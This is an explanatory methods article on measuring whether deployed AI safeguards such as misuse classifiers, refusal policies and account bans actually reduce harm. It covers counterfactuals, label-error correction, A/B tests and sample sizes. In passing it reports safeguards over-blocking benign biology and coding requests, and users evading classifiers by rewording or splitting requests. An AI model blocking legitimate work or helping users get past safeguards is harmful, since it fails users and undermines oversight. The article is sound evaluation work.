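# Quasi-experimental designs for estimating the causal effects of deployed AI safeguards

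## What it means for a safeguard to work, and why usage records alone do not show it

A safeguard is any measure an AI company adds to a live system to prevent misuse or harm, such as an automated filter, a refusal policy, a limit on who can use a capability, or an account ban. Whether a safeguard works is a causal question about what changed because of it. Companies hold telemetry, the records they collect from live use, including conversations, flags, refusals, bans and user reports. Telemetry is a natural source of evidence, but it does not by itself show what the safeguard changed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across real-world uses among the key challenges for policymakers.

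Suppose a provider updates its misuse classifier, an automated system that scores requests or responses and triggers a block, a warning or a review when the score is high. The classifier flags 50 of every 100,000 conversations in the month before the update and 30 in the month after. This 40% drop in the flag rate does not by itself show that the update cut misuse by 40%.

The flag rate may have fallen because the safeguard reduced misuse, as people who kept getting blocked gave up. But the same people may have continued and learned to word their requests so that the classifier misses them. The update may also have changed the threshold, so that some requests that used to be flagged no longer are. Or the product may have attracted more ordinary users. If the provider had 500 flags among 1 million conversations before the update and 500 among about 1.67 million after it, the rate falls from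 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations even though no misuser has changed their behaviour.

Developers do change thresholds in practice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that stopped almost all biology queries, then retrained it to let through benign ones, such as questions about lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Someone who saw only the fallback count might mistake the drop for a collapse in attempted misuse, when it came from retraining the classifier.

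### Safeguards and the records they leave

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide for developers, sorts safeguards by what they protect. System safeguards stop people who can already use a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. They include refusals trained into the model and classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep people out altogether. OpenAI used one when it restricted the advanced cybersecurity uses of its Astra model to a small group of testers at launch, as planned in *Path to Astra* (2026). Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For example, a team may respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are techniques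 for getting past a model's protections.

Each safeguard leaves its own kind of record. A classifier produces flags, a refusal policy produces conversations in which the model declined, and a ban produces an entry in an enforcement log and sometimes an appeal. Anthropic also groups conversations by topic and summarizes each account's activity. Both methods can reveal misuse that no single conversation would show, such as an automated influence operation.

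Some of these counts are public, and they are hard to interpret for the same reasons as the invented case. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the next half-year. Later editions of the second page report 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). Misuse of Claude seems unlikely to have fallen by a third and then grown sixteenfold within a year. The stated grounds for bans did change. The earlier pages describe bans for breaches of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not break the totals down by cause.

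OpenAI's reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material are also hard to interpret. They rose about 80-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A spokesperson pointed to greater capacity to review content, new features that accepted image uploads, and a growing user base. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a still higher count of 126,597 for the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, so the count does not measure the number of people or offences.

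### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of harmful requests a user sends in a given month if the new classifier is running, and Y(0) the number the same user sends in that month if it is not. The classifier's causal effect on that user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). The classifier is either running for that user or not, so the logs can contain at most one of the two numbers. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986 (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, in *Challenges in Statistics*). *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three formal frameworks, presents it as a missing-data problem in which every unit lacks at least one value. Collecting more logs cannot supply the missing value, because the requests it would count were never sent. Researchers therefore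 try to estimate average effects instead of individual ones.

Usage records lack the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same users over the same period without the safeguard. In the invented case, that is the flag rate the old classifier would have produced in the second month. The provider does not know this rate and uses the previous month's 50 instead. If new, ordinary users would have brought the rate down to the observed 30 anyway, the update had no effect on it. If a jailbreak was spreading and the rate would have climbed to 70, the update lowered it by 40, twice the apparent drop. If the rate would have fallen to 25, the update raised it. The provider's logs would look the same in all three cases. Moreover, this is only the effect on flags, which differs from the effect on misuse.

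A study must first define its estimand, the exact effect it aims to estimate. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, list its parts as the population, the actions compared, the outcome, the start and end of follow-up, and the contrast between the outcomes. The question "Did the classifier reduce misuse?" does not specify nearly all of these. A usable version might be the difference in completed harmful requests per 1,000 accounts over 30 days between running the new classifier at a stated threshold with blocking and leaving the old one in place, among consumer accounts active on the day of the update. The actions need that much detail because a classifier that blocks and one that only warns are different treatments, even if their code is identical.

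The size of the effect depends on which population it is averaged over. Suppose the provider has a million users, and the classifier blocks 1,000 of them, each of whom then sends two fewer harmful requests than they would have otherwise. The average effect on those blocked is −2. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the average effect on all users is −0.002, which could easily be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation in traffic. A team studying how a block affects the person blocked needs the first average, while a team deciding whether to run the classifier needs the second. However, people who are never blocked may also change their behaviour. Some may refrain from misuse because they know the classifier exists, and some legitimate researchers may stop asking. Opposite reactions can also offset each other in either average, for example when casual misusers give up and determined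 ones try harder.

When a rollout is imperfect, a safeguard's effect can be defined in two ways. In medicine, Hernán and colleagues separate the effect of assignment, which compares people by the treatment they were meant to get, from the per-protocol effect, which is what would have happened if everybody had received it as specified. The two differ if, for example, some users stay on an old version of the app where the new classifier does not run. Dropping those users from the analysis does not recover the per-protocol effect, since people who put off updates may differ in other ways too. Bans raise a related issue because a banned account sends no harmful requests, so the count per account falls by construction, much as a patient who dies of something else can no longer have the heart attack under study. Researchers must decide in advance how the estimand counts such accounts, and whether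 it follows accounts or the people behind them.

### How a comparison goes wrong

If the same users a month earlier make a poor stand-in for the counterfactual, other users may look like a better one. The provider could compare people it blocked with people it did not. The trouble is selection: people did not end up in the two groups by chance. Writing E for an average, and letting Y(1) and Y(0) now stand for a user's later harmful requests with and without a block, the comparison splits into two parts:

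E[Y | blocked] − E[Y | not blocked] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | blocked] + (E[Y(0) | blocked] − E[Y(0) | not blocked])

The first term on the right is the effect of blocking on the users who were blocked. The bracket is the difference that would have existed between the two groups without any blocking. Suppose that blocked users go on to send 20 harmful requests per 100 users in the next month, and the others send 1 per 100. Blocking appears to add 19. If the blocked users would have sent 35 without the block, the block's real effect was −15, and selection contributed +34.

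Providers deliberately vary safeguards between accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one factor in its safeguards. An account's history is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the safeguard and the outcome, so its influence can be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. Analysts can adjust for confounders they have recorded, but not for a user's intentions, which are not in the logs.

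Confounders can also affect when a safeguard is introduced. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9, suspended it for everyone after a US export control order on June 12, and brought it back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier and a temporary usage allowance for subscribers. A difference in flags between early June and early July could come from the classifier, the allowance, the publicity, or the mix of people who came back.

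Selection affects which cases enter the record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of the misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models' stronger safeguards could explain this, but so could limited public access and the way Anthropic selected cases. The public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, warning that they are not typical. The report also could not include misuse that the company failed to detect.

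Even a fair comparison group can mislead if the safeguard affects it indirectly. Interference occurs when one user's or provider's treatment affects the outcomes of others, including those in the control group. The notation above excludes this by assuming that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own treatment. In Cinelli and colleagues' example of a rental marketplace, extra information about some properties may draw customers away from the others, so the gap between the two sets exaggerates what would happen if every property had it. Similarly, a user who meets a new version of a classifier might find a way round it and post the method where users on the old version read it. Interference can also occur through shared training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform whose recommender learns from all users'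 pooled behaviour, so treated users' reactions can affect what untreated users see. The researchers treated only 10% of users and altered about 0.25% of the content recommended to them each day, which in their view limited the problem without removing it. A provider that retrains one classifier on all users' flags faces the same risk.

### Four outcomes that pass for one

Claims that a safeguard works can refer to quite different outcomes. The easiest to measure is how the model responds. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on prompts the company selected, but the tests do not measure how many people send such prompts or what they do after a refusal.

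The refusal rate does not measure how much misuse people attempt or complete. A refusal stops one request, but the user may rephrase it or break the task into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues list both as ways around current safeguards. Refusals per request can therefore rise while the number of people who eventually get what they wanted stays the same.

A safeguard can also be judged by its effect on harm in the world. In the Fable 5 episode, the export order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new classifier probably changed very little about what attackers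 can do, even though it changed Fable 5's behavior.

Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists the assessment of deployed safeguards as an open problem and suggests tracing circulating material back to the models that produced it, which would require measurement across platforms. Where such data is missing, developers can model a safeguard's effect on misuse. The method in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes the effort expert testers need to defeat a safeguard and uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much that effort would deter real misusers. This is a reasonable way to decide on a release before any field data exists, but the estimated effect depends on the model's assumptions, which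 can only be tested in live use.

The remaining outcome is legitimate use lost to false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that its new cybersecurity classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, so the update worsened this outcome while improving another. Appeals show part of this loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000, or about 11%, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. Those rates cover only people who appealed, so they miss users such as a chemist who gets a refusal and goes elsewhere.

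### Experiments and quasi-experiments

Random assignment prevents selection bias. If chance alone decides which users get the new classifier, the two groups have the same potential outcomes on average, even if they depend on characteristics nobody recorded. The untreated group's results can then be used to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the classifier. Cinelli and colleagues call randomisation the gold standard of causal inference and note that large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year. Randomisation does not prevent interference, however, and a count of flags is not a measure of harm even in a randomised experiment.

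A quasi-experiment estimates a causal effect from differences in exposure that the researcher did not randomise. This requires an assumption about why exposure differed. The data usually cannot confirm that assumption, so the argument for it must rest partly on knowledge of how the provider made its decisions. A/B tests, in which a provider randomly assigns live users to one of two versions of a system, are the standard for judging quasi-experiments. Hernán and colleagues recommend writing down the randomised trial that would answer the question, then designing the observational study to imitate it.

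In shadow running, which often accompanies A/B tests, a classifier scores live traffic but the scores trigger no action. An interrupted time series compares an outcome after a change with what its earlier trend would predict. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period. A synthetic control replaces the single untreated group with a weighted mix of several. Staged rollouts introduce a change to different users, regions or products at different dates, so those without the change yet can serve as a comparison. A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off that determines treatment. Researchers also search existing logs for cases where something close to chance determined who encountered the safeguard.

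## Measuring misuse when the safeguard changes what gets counted

All of these designs compare an outcome between groups or periods. When the outcome is misuse, a provider usually measures it with a classifier, often the same one that does the blocking. In that case, changing the safeguard also changes how misuse is measured. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in shadow running, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. If those rates held on the same traffic, a provider that replaced the earlier system with the newer one would see its flags fall by 87% even though users were making the same requests.

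### What a flag count contains

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common misuse is in the traffic, so the same classifier can be precise on one product and imprecise on another.

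Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 conversations are misuse, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 16 of the 20 harmful conversations and about 50 of the 99,980 harmless ones, so its precision is about 24% (16 of 66) despite the low false-positive rate.

Suppose a new safeguard halves misuse, from 20 harmful conversations to 10, and the provider keeps counting with the old classifier. The classifier flags 8 of the remaining 10 and the same 50 harmless conversations as before, so the count falls from 66 to 58. The 50% drop in misuse looks like a 12% drop because the number of false alarms hasn't changed. The absolute change is more accurate, since the false alarms cancel in the subtraction. Dividing the 8 fewer flags by 0.8, the share of harmful conversations the classifier flags, gives 10 fewer harmful conversations. But without the base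 rate, the provider can't tell whether those 10 are half of all misuse or a twentieth of it.

The same drop can also occur when misuse has not changed at all:

| Situation | Misuse per 100,000 | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 80% | 0.05% | 66 |
| Misuse halves | 10 | 80% | 0.05% | 58 |
| Users reword their requests | 20 | 40% | 0.05% | 58 |
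| Provider trims false alarms | 20 | 80% | 0.042% | 58 |

Anthropic reduced false alarms on a much larger scale when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, but the new version still blocks dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. The team that runs the classifier counts blocking a virologist's question as a correct decision. An analyst measuring misuse would count it as a false positive, and therefore cannot simply use the team's precision figure.

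A count of flagged misuse can be nearly worthless if the classifier misses most cases, because even a flag rate near zero is then compatible with almost any amount of misuse. *Catching One in Five (2026)* examines an automated judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing, although defects were present.

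### Correcting the count

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards from flags to misuse. The flag rate is the sum of the harmful conversations caught and the harmless ones flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* does, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

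true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00066 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1), or about 0.0002, which recovers the 20 per 100,000.

Small errors in the specificity can change the corrected estimate greatly. If the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 0.04% instead of 0.05%, the formula gives 33 cases per 100,000. At 0.06% it gives 7 or 8, and at 0.07% it gives a negative number. Estimating the rate precisely enough requires reviewing many conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 harmless ones would expect to find about five false positives, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.016% to 0.117%. The corrected estimate could then be anything from zero to about 62 per 100,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* applied the formula to pairs of reviewers' comments, with a specificity estimated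 from 94 pairs. The formula could give a positive estimate only where the classifier marked more than 3.2% of pairs as similar, and the researchers set anything lower to zero. That is tolerable for something common, but a calibration sample of that size would be useless for something as rare as misuse.

Error rates from a test set are no substitute for error rates on live traffic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm (2026)* found that a language model agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of labels for chatbot replies. The researchers chose the replies to include plenty of positives, however, and they warn that the figure does not describe accuracy in the wider population. OpenAI gives a similar warning about error rates on one of GPT-5.6's safety benchmarks, which it built from cases its existing models handled badly.

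The correction also fails when error rates change between the periods or groups. After the users reworded their requests, an analyst who applies the old sensitivity of 80% to the 58 flags gets 10 per 100,000 and concludes that misuse halved, when it did not change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the equivalent mistake in comparisons of two AI models, where researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for the other. The bias grows as the formula's denominator shrinks. In a simulation where the denominator was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. On a set of biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The denominator in the worked example is 0.8, which is large enough to pass a check on its size, but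 the correction could still fail because misuse is rare.

A classifier's errors can also follow the pattern that a study is trying to measure. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels. It fell slightly according to the human labels. The standard correction more than doubled the false trend, because it divides the whole trend, including the error, by a number below one. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this bias may not affect AI telemetry, but a similar one easily could. For example, if a provider launches a tool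 for security professionals in the month it changes its classifier, harmless talk of exploits will become more common, and false alarms probably will too.

Random assignment does not remove this problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0 and machine-labelled outcomes. Random mistakes on 15% of cases shrank the estimate to 0.62. A more accurate labeller, right 93.6% of the time, gave a worse estimate of 0.37 because it missed 25% of the true cases in the treated group but only 1% in the control group. A third, with almost the same accuracy but the opposite bias, gave 1.43. Yang and Wang also had eight language models grade the essays from a real randomised trial of a literacy programme. The models' scores gave estimated effects of 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders' scores. In a safeguard trial, errors could differ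 between groups because treated conversations contain more refusals, and a labeller may take a refusal as a sign that the request was harmful.

### Keeping the ruler fixed

A provider can measure misuse with a separate classifier that stays fixed, scoring traffic before and after the safeguard changes and never using those scores to block anything. Retraining the safeguard then doesn't change how misuse is counted.

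The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a system on roughly this principle every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that labels a daily sample of posts purely for measurement, separately from the models that enforce the rules. The team keeps the labeller on the same version when it can and checks it against expert-labelled posts. When the measure jumps, staff relabel the same posts and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

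A frozen classifier can still become less sensitive when users change their wording. The risk is greatest if the classifier is an old copy of the safeguard, because wording that evades one will probably evade the other, and the count will then fall just when evasion succeeds. Training the classifier on different data reduces this risk, but it may still miss jailbreaks invented after its training. Even with a frozen classifier, the safeguard changes the text being scored. A blocked conversation contains no harmful answer, so a classifier that scores whole conversations will count fewer cases even if people try just as often. The provider should score requests alone to measure attempts, and responses to measure completed misuse.

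If nobody froze a classifier in advance, the provider can run the new one over stored logs from before the change. Suppose the old classifier flagged 66 conversations per 100,000 in May and the new one flagged 58 in June. If the new one also flags 58 per 100,000 in the May logs, the change of classifier accounts for the whole drop. Rescoring can introduce its own bias, though, because developers often train a new classifier on misuse they caught earlier. It may therefore recognise May's misuse better than June's, which would make misuse appear to fall. The old safeguard also affected what the old logs contain, since a user who gave up when it blocked their second message never sent a third. And if the classifier is a language model, it may label the same text differently on a second run. When Yue ran Haiku on the same comments again, 2.4% of the labels changed, although the overall trend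 barely moved.

### Adding human labels

None of this establishes how many conversations are really harmful, so people have to read some of them. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate if the readers make no mistakes, but if 20 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain only about two. A false-positive rate of just 0.1% would add about ten false cases to those two. Having a second person check each conversation that the first reader marks as harmful would remove many of the false cases. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers matched the experts better than a single reviewer did.

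Reviewers start with the flagged conversations because they are few and easy to find, but reading them measures only the classifier's precision, not how much misuse it missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that sorted 35,618 LinkedIn job postings into remote and on-site. Almost everything it labelled as remote was remote, so it would have passed a precision check. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed were better paid than the ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was almost 40% too low. Labelling more postings would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. A safeguard classifier may similarly miss the most skilled misusers, whom the provider most wants to stop.

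Missed cases are hard to find. In 10 million conversations at the example's rates, the classifier flags about 6,600 and misses 400 harmful ones among the 9.99 million it doesn't flag. A reviewer who reads 500 unflagged conversations at random will almost certainly find no harmful ones. If they do find one, it represents 20,000 conversations and raises the estimate by 200 per 100,000, ten times the true rate.

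Weighted sampling lets a provider find misuse by reviewing fewer conversations. The provider gives riskier-looking conversations a higher chance of selection, records that chance, and weights each conversation by the inverse of that chance. A conversation with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts for one-fiftieth as much, so oversampling does not inflate the estimate. At Pinterest, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample, depending on the policy area. If the risk score deteriorates, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive weighting filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but its interval was 2.9 times as wide as the one from moderate weighting because a handful of unlikely draws carried enormous weights. A well-disguised misuse case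 would be such a draw, since its risk score would be low.

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones. For a simple rate, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give this estimate:

true rate ≈ average machine label on the unread conversations + average of (human label − machine label) on the conversations people read

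In the worked example, the classifier's average is 66 per 100,000. If human reviewers find that it overcounts by a net 46, the estimate is 20. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided that the conversations people review are a random sample of the same traffic or the analyst corrects for unequal chances of selection. A provider comparing two periods therefore needs human labels from both. The developers also must not have trained the classifier on the reviewed conversations, or its errors will look too small.

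Song and colleagues' variance formula implies that, when people read only a small share of the data, machine labels improve the estimate only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, this means the classifier's precision must be above one half. The example's classifier has a precision of 24%, so adding its flags would widen the confidence interval compared with using the human labels alone. PPI++, a refinement, prevents this by giving the machine labels less weight, but here it would narrow the interval by only about 10%.

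With rare outcomes, the intervals can also be wrong. *Pro-Active Inference (2026)* reports severe undercoverage on a rare-event dataset, where the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. In the worst case in Yue's simulated audits, PPI++ intervals contained it only 55% of the time. Having people label the comments that most affected the trend fixed the undercoverage with as few as 250 labels, and 1,000 were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. But 7.6% of those news comments were toxic, almost 400 times the rate of misuse in the example.

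When human labels are too scarce, a study can at least calculate how bad the labelling errors would have to be to change its conclusion. *RAW (2026)*, a study of refusals by deployed chatbots, used a language model to classify replies as refusals or not. It repeated the analysis with a second model, then calculated how much outcome-related mislabelling it would take to reverse each result.

### Bans, reports and outside counts

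The number of account bans can change even when the amount of misuse does not, although a ban seems like firmer evidence than a flag because somebody has decided that the account broke the rules. The count rises when a provider automates enforcement, hires investigators or adds new grounds for bans. It also rises when banned people open new accounts and lose those too, so ineffective bans can add more to the total than effective ones. It falls when reviewers have a backlog or misusers hide better. If classifier flags prompt the bans, a new classifier changes this count as well.

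User reports depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured prevalence of violations, and point out that people do not always report content they went looking for. This problem is worse for chatbots, where the person asking for help with a crime is often the only witness. Reports are more useful for recording bad answers and false alarms, and Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) note in *From More to Better* that they can reveal failures that aggregate measures miss. But the number of these reports also depends on what users can see. Anthropic originally did not tell users when Fable 5 limited its help with some requests about developing frontier AI models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reversed this after an outcry and began to show users each time a request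 fell back to another model. Complaints about false alarms could rise after such a change even if the classifier made no more mistakes.

Threat-intelligence reports describe operations that a company's investigators have uncovered. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, say that OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That total, like the set of cases in Anthropic's misuse report, covers only what investigators found and the company chose to publish. More staff, a tip from another company or a decision to publish smaller cases can raise the number. These reports are good evidence of how people misuse models, for example that they mostly use AI to speed up old methods, but the number of cases is a poor measure of how often misuse happens.

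Outside counts do not depend on a single provider's decisions, but they have the same weakness on a larger scale. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The count rose 22-fold in the last year, but NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon, which was scanning the data it used to train AI models.

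Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces how the figures for the first half of 2025 misled people. The reporting form had one box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times for apparent matches with known abuse images in its training data, and said none of the reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives. The New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated images, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The misunderstanding lasted about six months. Press attention can also distort a count more directly, by prompting people to report things they would previously have ignored, or when a database collects its incidents from news stories.

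Legal changes also affect what gets counted. NCMEC's reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it. Reports of sadistic online exploitation more than doubled, which NCMEC attributes largely to better reporting by companies. Five companies sent over 75% of all company reports, so a new policy at one of them can change the national total.

An analyst using such a series can restrict it to companies that reported throughout, leave out categories whose reporting rules changed, and check whether a jump coincides with a new law or form. Those checks would have shown Amazon's share of the increase but not the reason for it. Amazon's reports contained so little detail that NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

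## A/B tests, shadow running and replayed prompts

A provider can choose at random which users get a new safeguard. The users who stay on the old version then supply the counterfactual, because they are exposed to the same news and newly published jailbreaks over the same weeks. Running both versions at once matters because rates of unwanted behaviour drift. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked these rates for OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and found that they typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions in those months, which may explain part of the drift.

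### An A/B test of a misuse classifier, step by step

The provider first chooses whether to randomise messages or accounts. Randomising messages gives a larger sample, but people can resend a message that the classifier blocks. If each message has a 50% chance of going to the old, laxer classifier, a persistent misuser needs two attempts on average to reach it. The logs would show the new classifier blocking far more messages than the old one, even though almost everyone would eventually get the response they wanted. Randomising accounts avoids this problem because all of an account's messages go to the same classifier.

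For business customers, it is better to randomise by organisation. Colleagues share prompts, so a workaround one finds would soon reach the others, whichever version they had. This leaves far fewer units, because a customer with 10,000 staff counts as one unit.

A provider can assign accounts to the two arms of a test by running each account's ID, together with a random string specific to the test, through a function that returns an effectively random number. Accounts with even numbers get the new classifier. Each account stays in the same arm throughout, and the random string keeps the split unrelated to those of earlier tests. People who hold accounts in both arms still make the comparison less accurate, because they experience both conditions.

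The team should count the accounts in each arm before looking at any results. If the logs contain 235,000 accounts in one arm and 230,000 in the other, something other than chance removed some of them, because that split is more than seven standard deviations from an even one. In a safeguard test, one likely cause is that the new classifier leads to more bans and banned accounts drop out of the activity log.

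The team also chooses its outcomes in advance. The main outcome might be whether an account completed at least one harmful request within 30 days. This would be judged by a measurement classifier that stays the same throughout the test and by human readers who do not know which arm they are reading. A second outcome might be whether the safeguard blocked a legitimate request. Choosing outcomes after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a safeguard that has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one outcome will be significant at the 5% level.

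Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a team tests for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential designs correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check. A separate rule should end the test early if the new version does damage, for example by blocking more than a stated share of legitimate users.

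When the test ends, the provider compares all accounts assigned to the new classifier with all accounts assigned to the old one, including accounts the provider banned and accounts the new classifier never reached. If the new classifier prevents 10 cases per 100,000 accounts where it runs, but a fifth of the accounts assigned to it use an outdated app where it doesn't run, the comparison shows 8 fewer cases per 100,000. Dividing 8 by 0.8, the share of accounts the classifier reached, gives the 10 cases prevented per 100,000 accounts reached, provided that the assignment itself changes nothing for people on the outdated app.

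### How many accounts the test needs

Misuse is rare, so even a large effect takes many accounts to detect. For two arms of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of accounts with the outcome under the old and new classifiers. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Treating the rates in the earlier worked example as rates per 100,000 accounts gives the following:

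| What happens and how the provider counts it | Old classifier | New classifier | Accounts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse halves, perfect labels | 20 | 10 | 235,000 |
| Misuse falls by a fifth, perfect labels | 20 | 16 | 1.8 million |
| Misuse halves, raw flags | 66 | 58 | 1.5 million |
| Misuse halves, people check every flag | 16 | 8 | 294,000 |

In the first row, the provider would expect 47 misusing accounts in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other. Chance alone would often produce a gap of about 8, and the expected gap is 2.8 times that. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more accounts because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

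The third row assumes that an imperfect classifier counts misuse. Its 50 false alarms per 100,000 accounts cancel out of the difference on average, but they add noise, and the classifier misses a fifth of the real cases. The test therefore needs over six times as many accounts as it would with perfect labels.

Human review avoids most of the increase in sample size caused by false alarms. If people read every flagged account and discard the false alarms, 16 true cases per 100,000 accounts remain in one arm and 8 in the other, and 294,000 accounts per arm are enough. Reviewers would read only about 365 flagged accounts in total. This assumes that the measurement classifier misses the same share of misuse in both arms, which won't be true if people learn to word their requests differently in response to the new safeguard.

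The formula assumes independent units. Ten conversations from one account contain less information than ten from different accounts, since someone who misuses the model once is likely to do so again. If the outcome is a rate per conversation, the usual correction multiplies the required number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per account and ρ measures how alike they are. With ten conversations per account and a ρ of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so detecting the fall from 20 to 10 requires about 130,000 conversations per arm instead of 23,500.

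Very active accounts make this worse. One automated account that sends 500 harmful requests can outweigh all the other accounts in its arm. Using a yes-or-no outcome for each account limits the influence of such accounts, but it will miss the effect of a safeguard that mainly makes persistent misusers send fewer requests.

### Holdouts

An A/B test usually ends after a few weeks, when the provider gives everyone the better version. A holdout keeps a small random group on the old version for months longer, which helps because people take time to respond to a safeguard. Suppose a new classifier cuts misuse from 20 to 10 per 100,000 accounts in the first month, but misuse climbs back to 18 by the fourth as workarounds spread. An analyst who ended the test after one month would conclude that the classifier halved misuse. Legitimate users may also react slowly. For example, a researcher may put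 up with several false alarms before moving to another provider.

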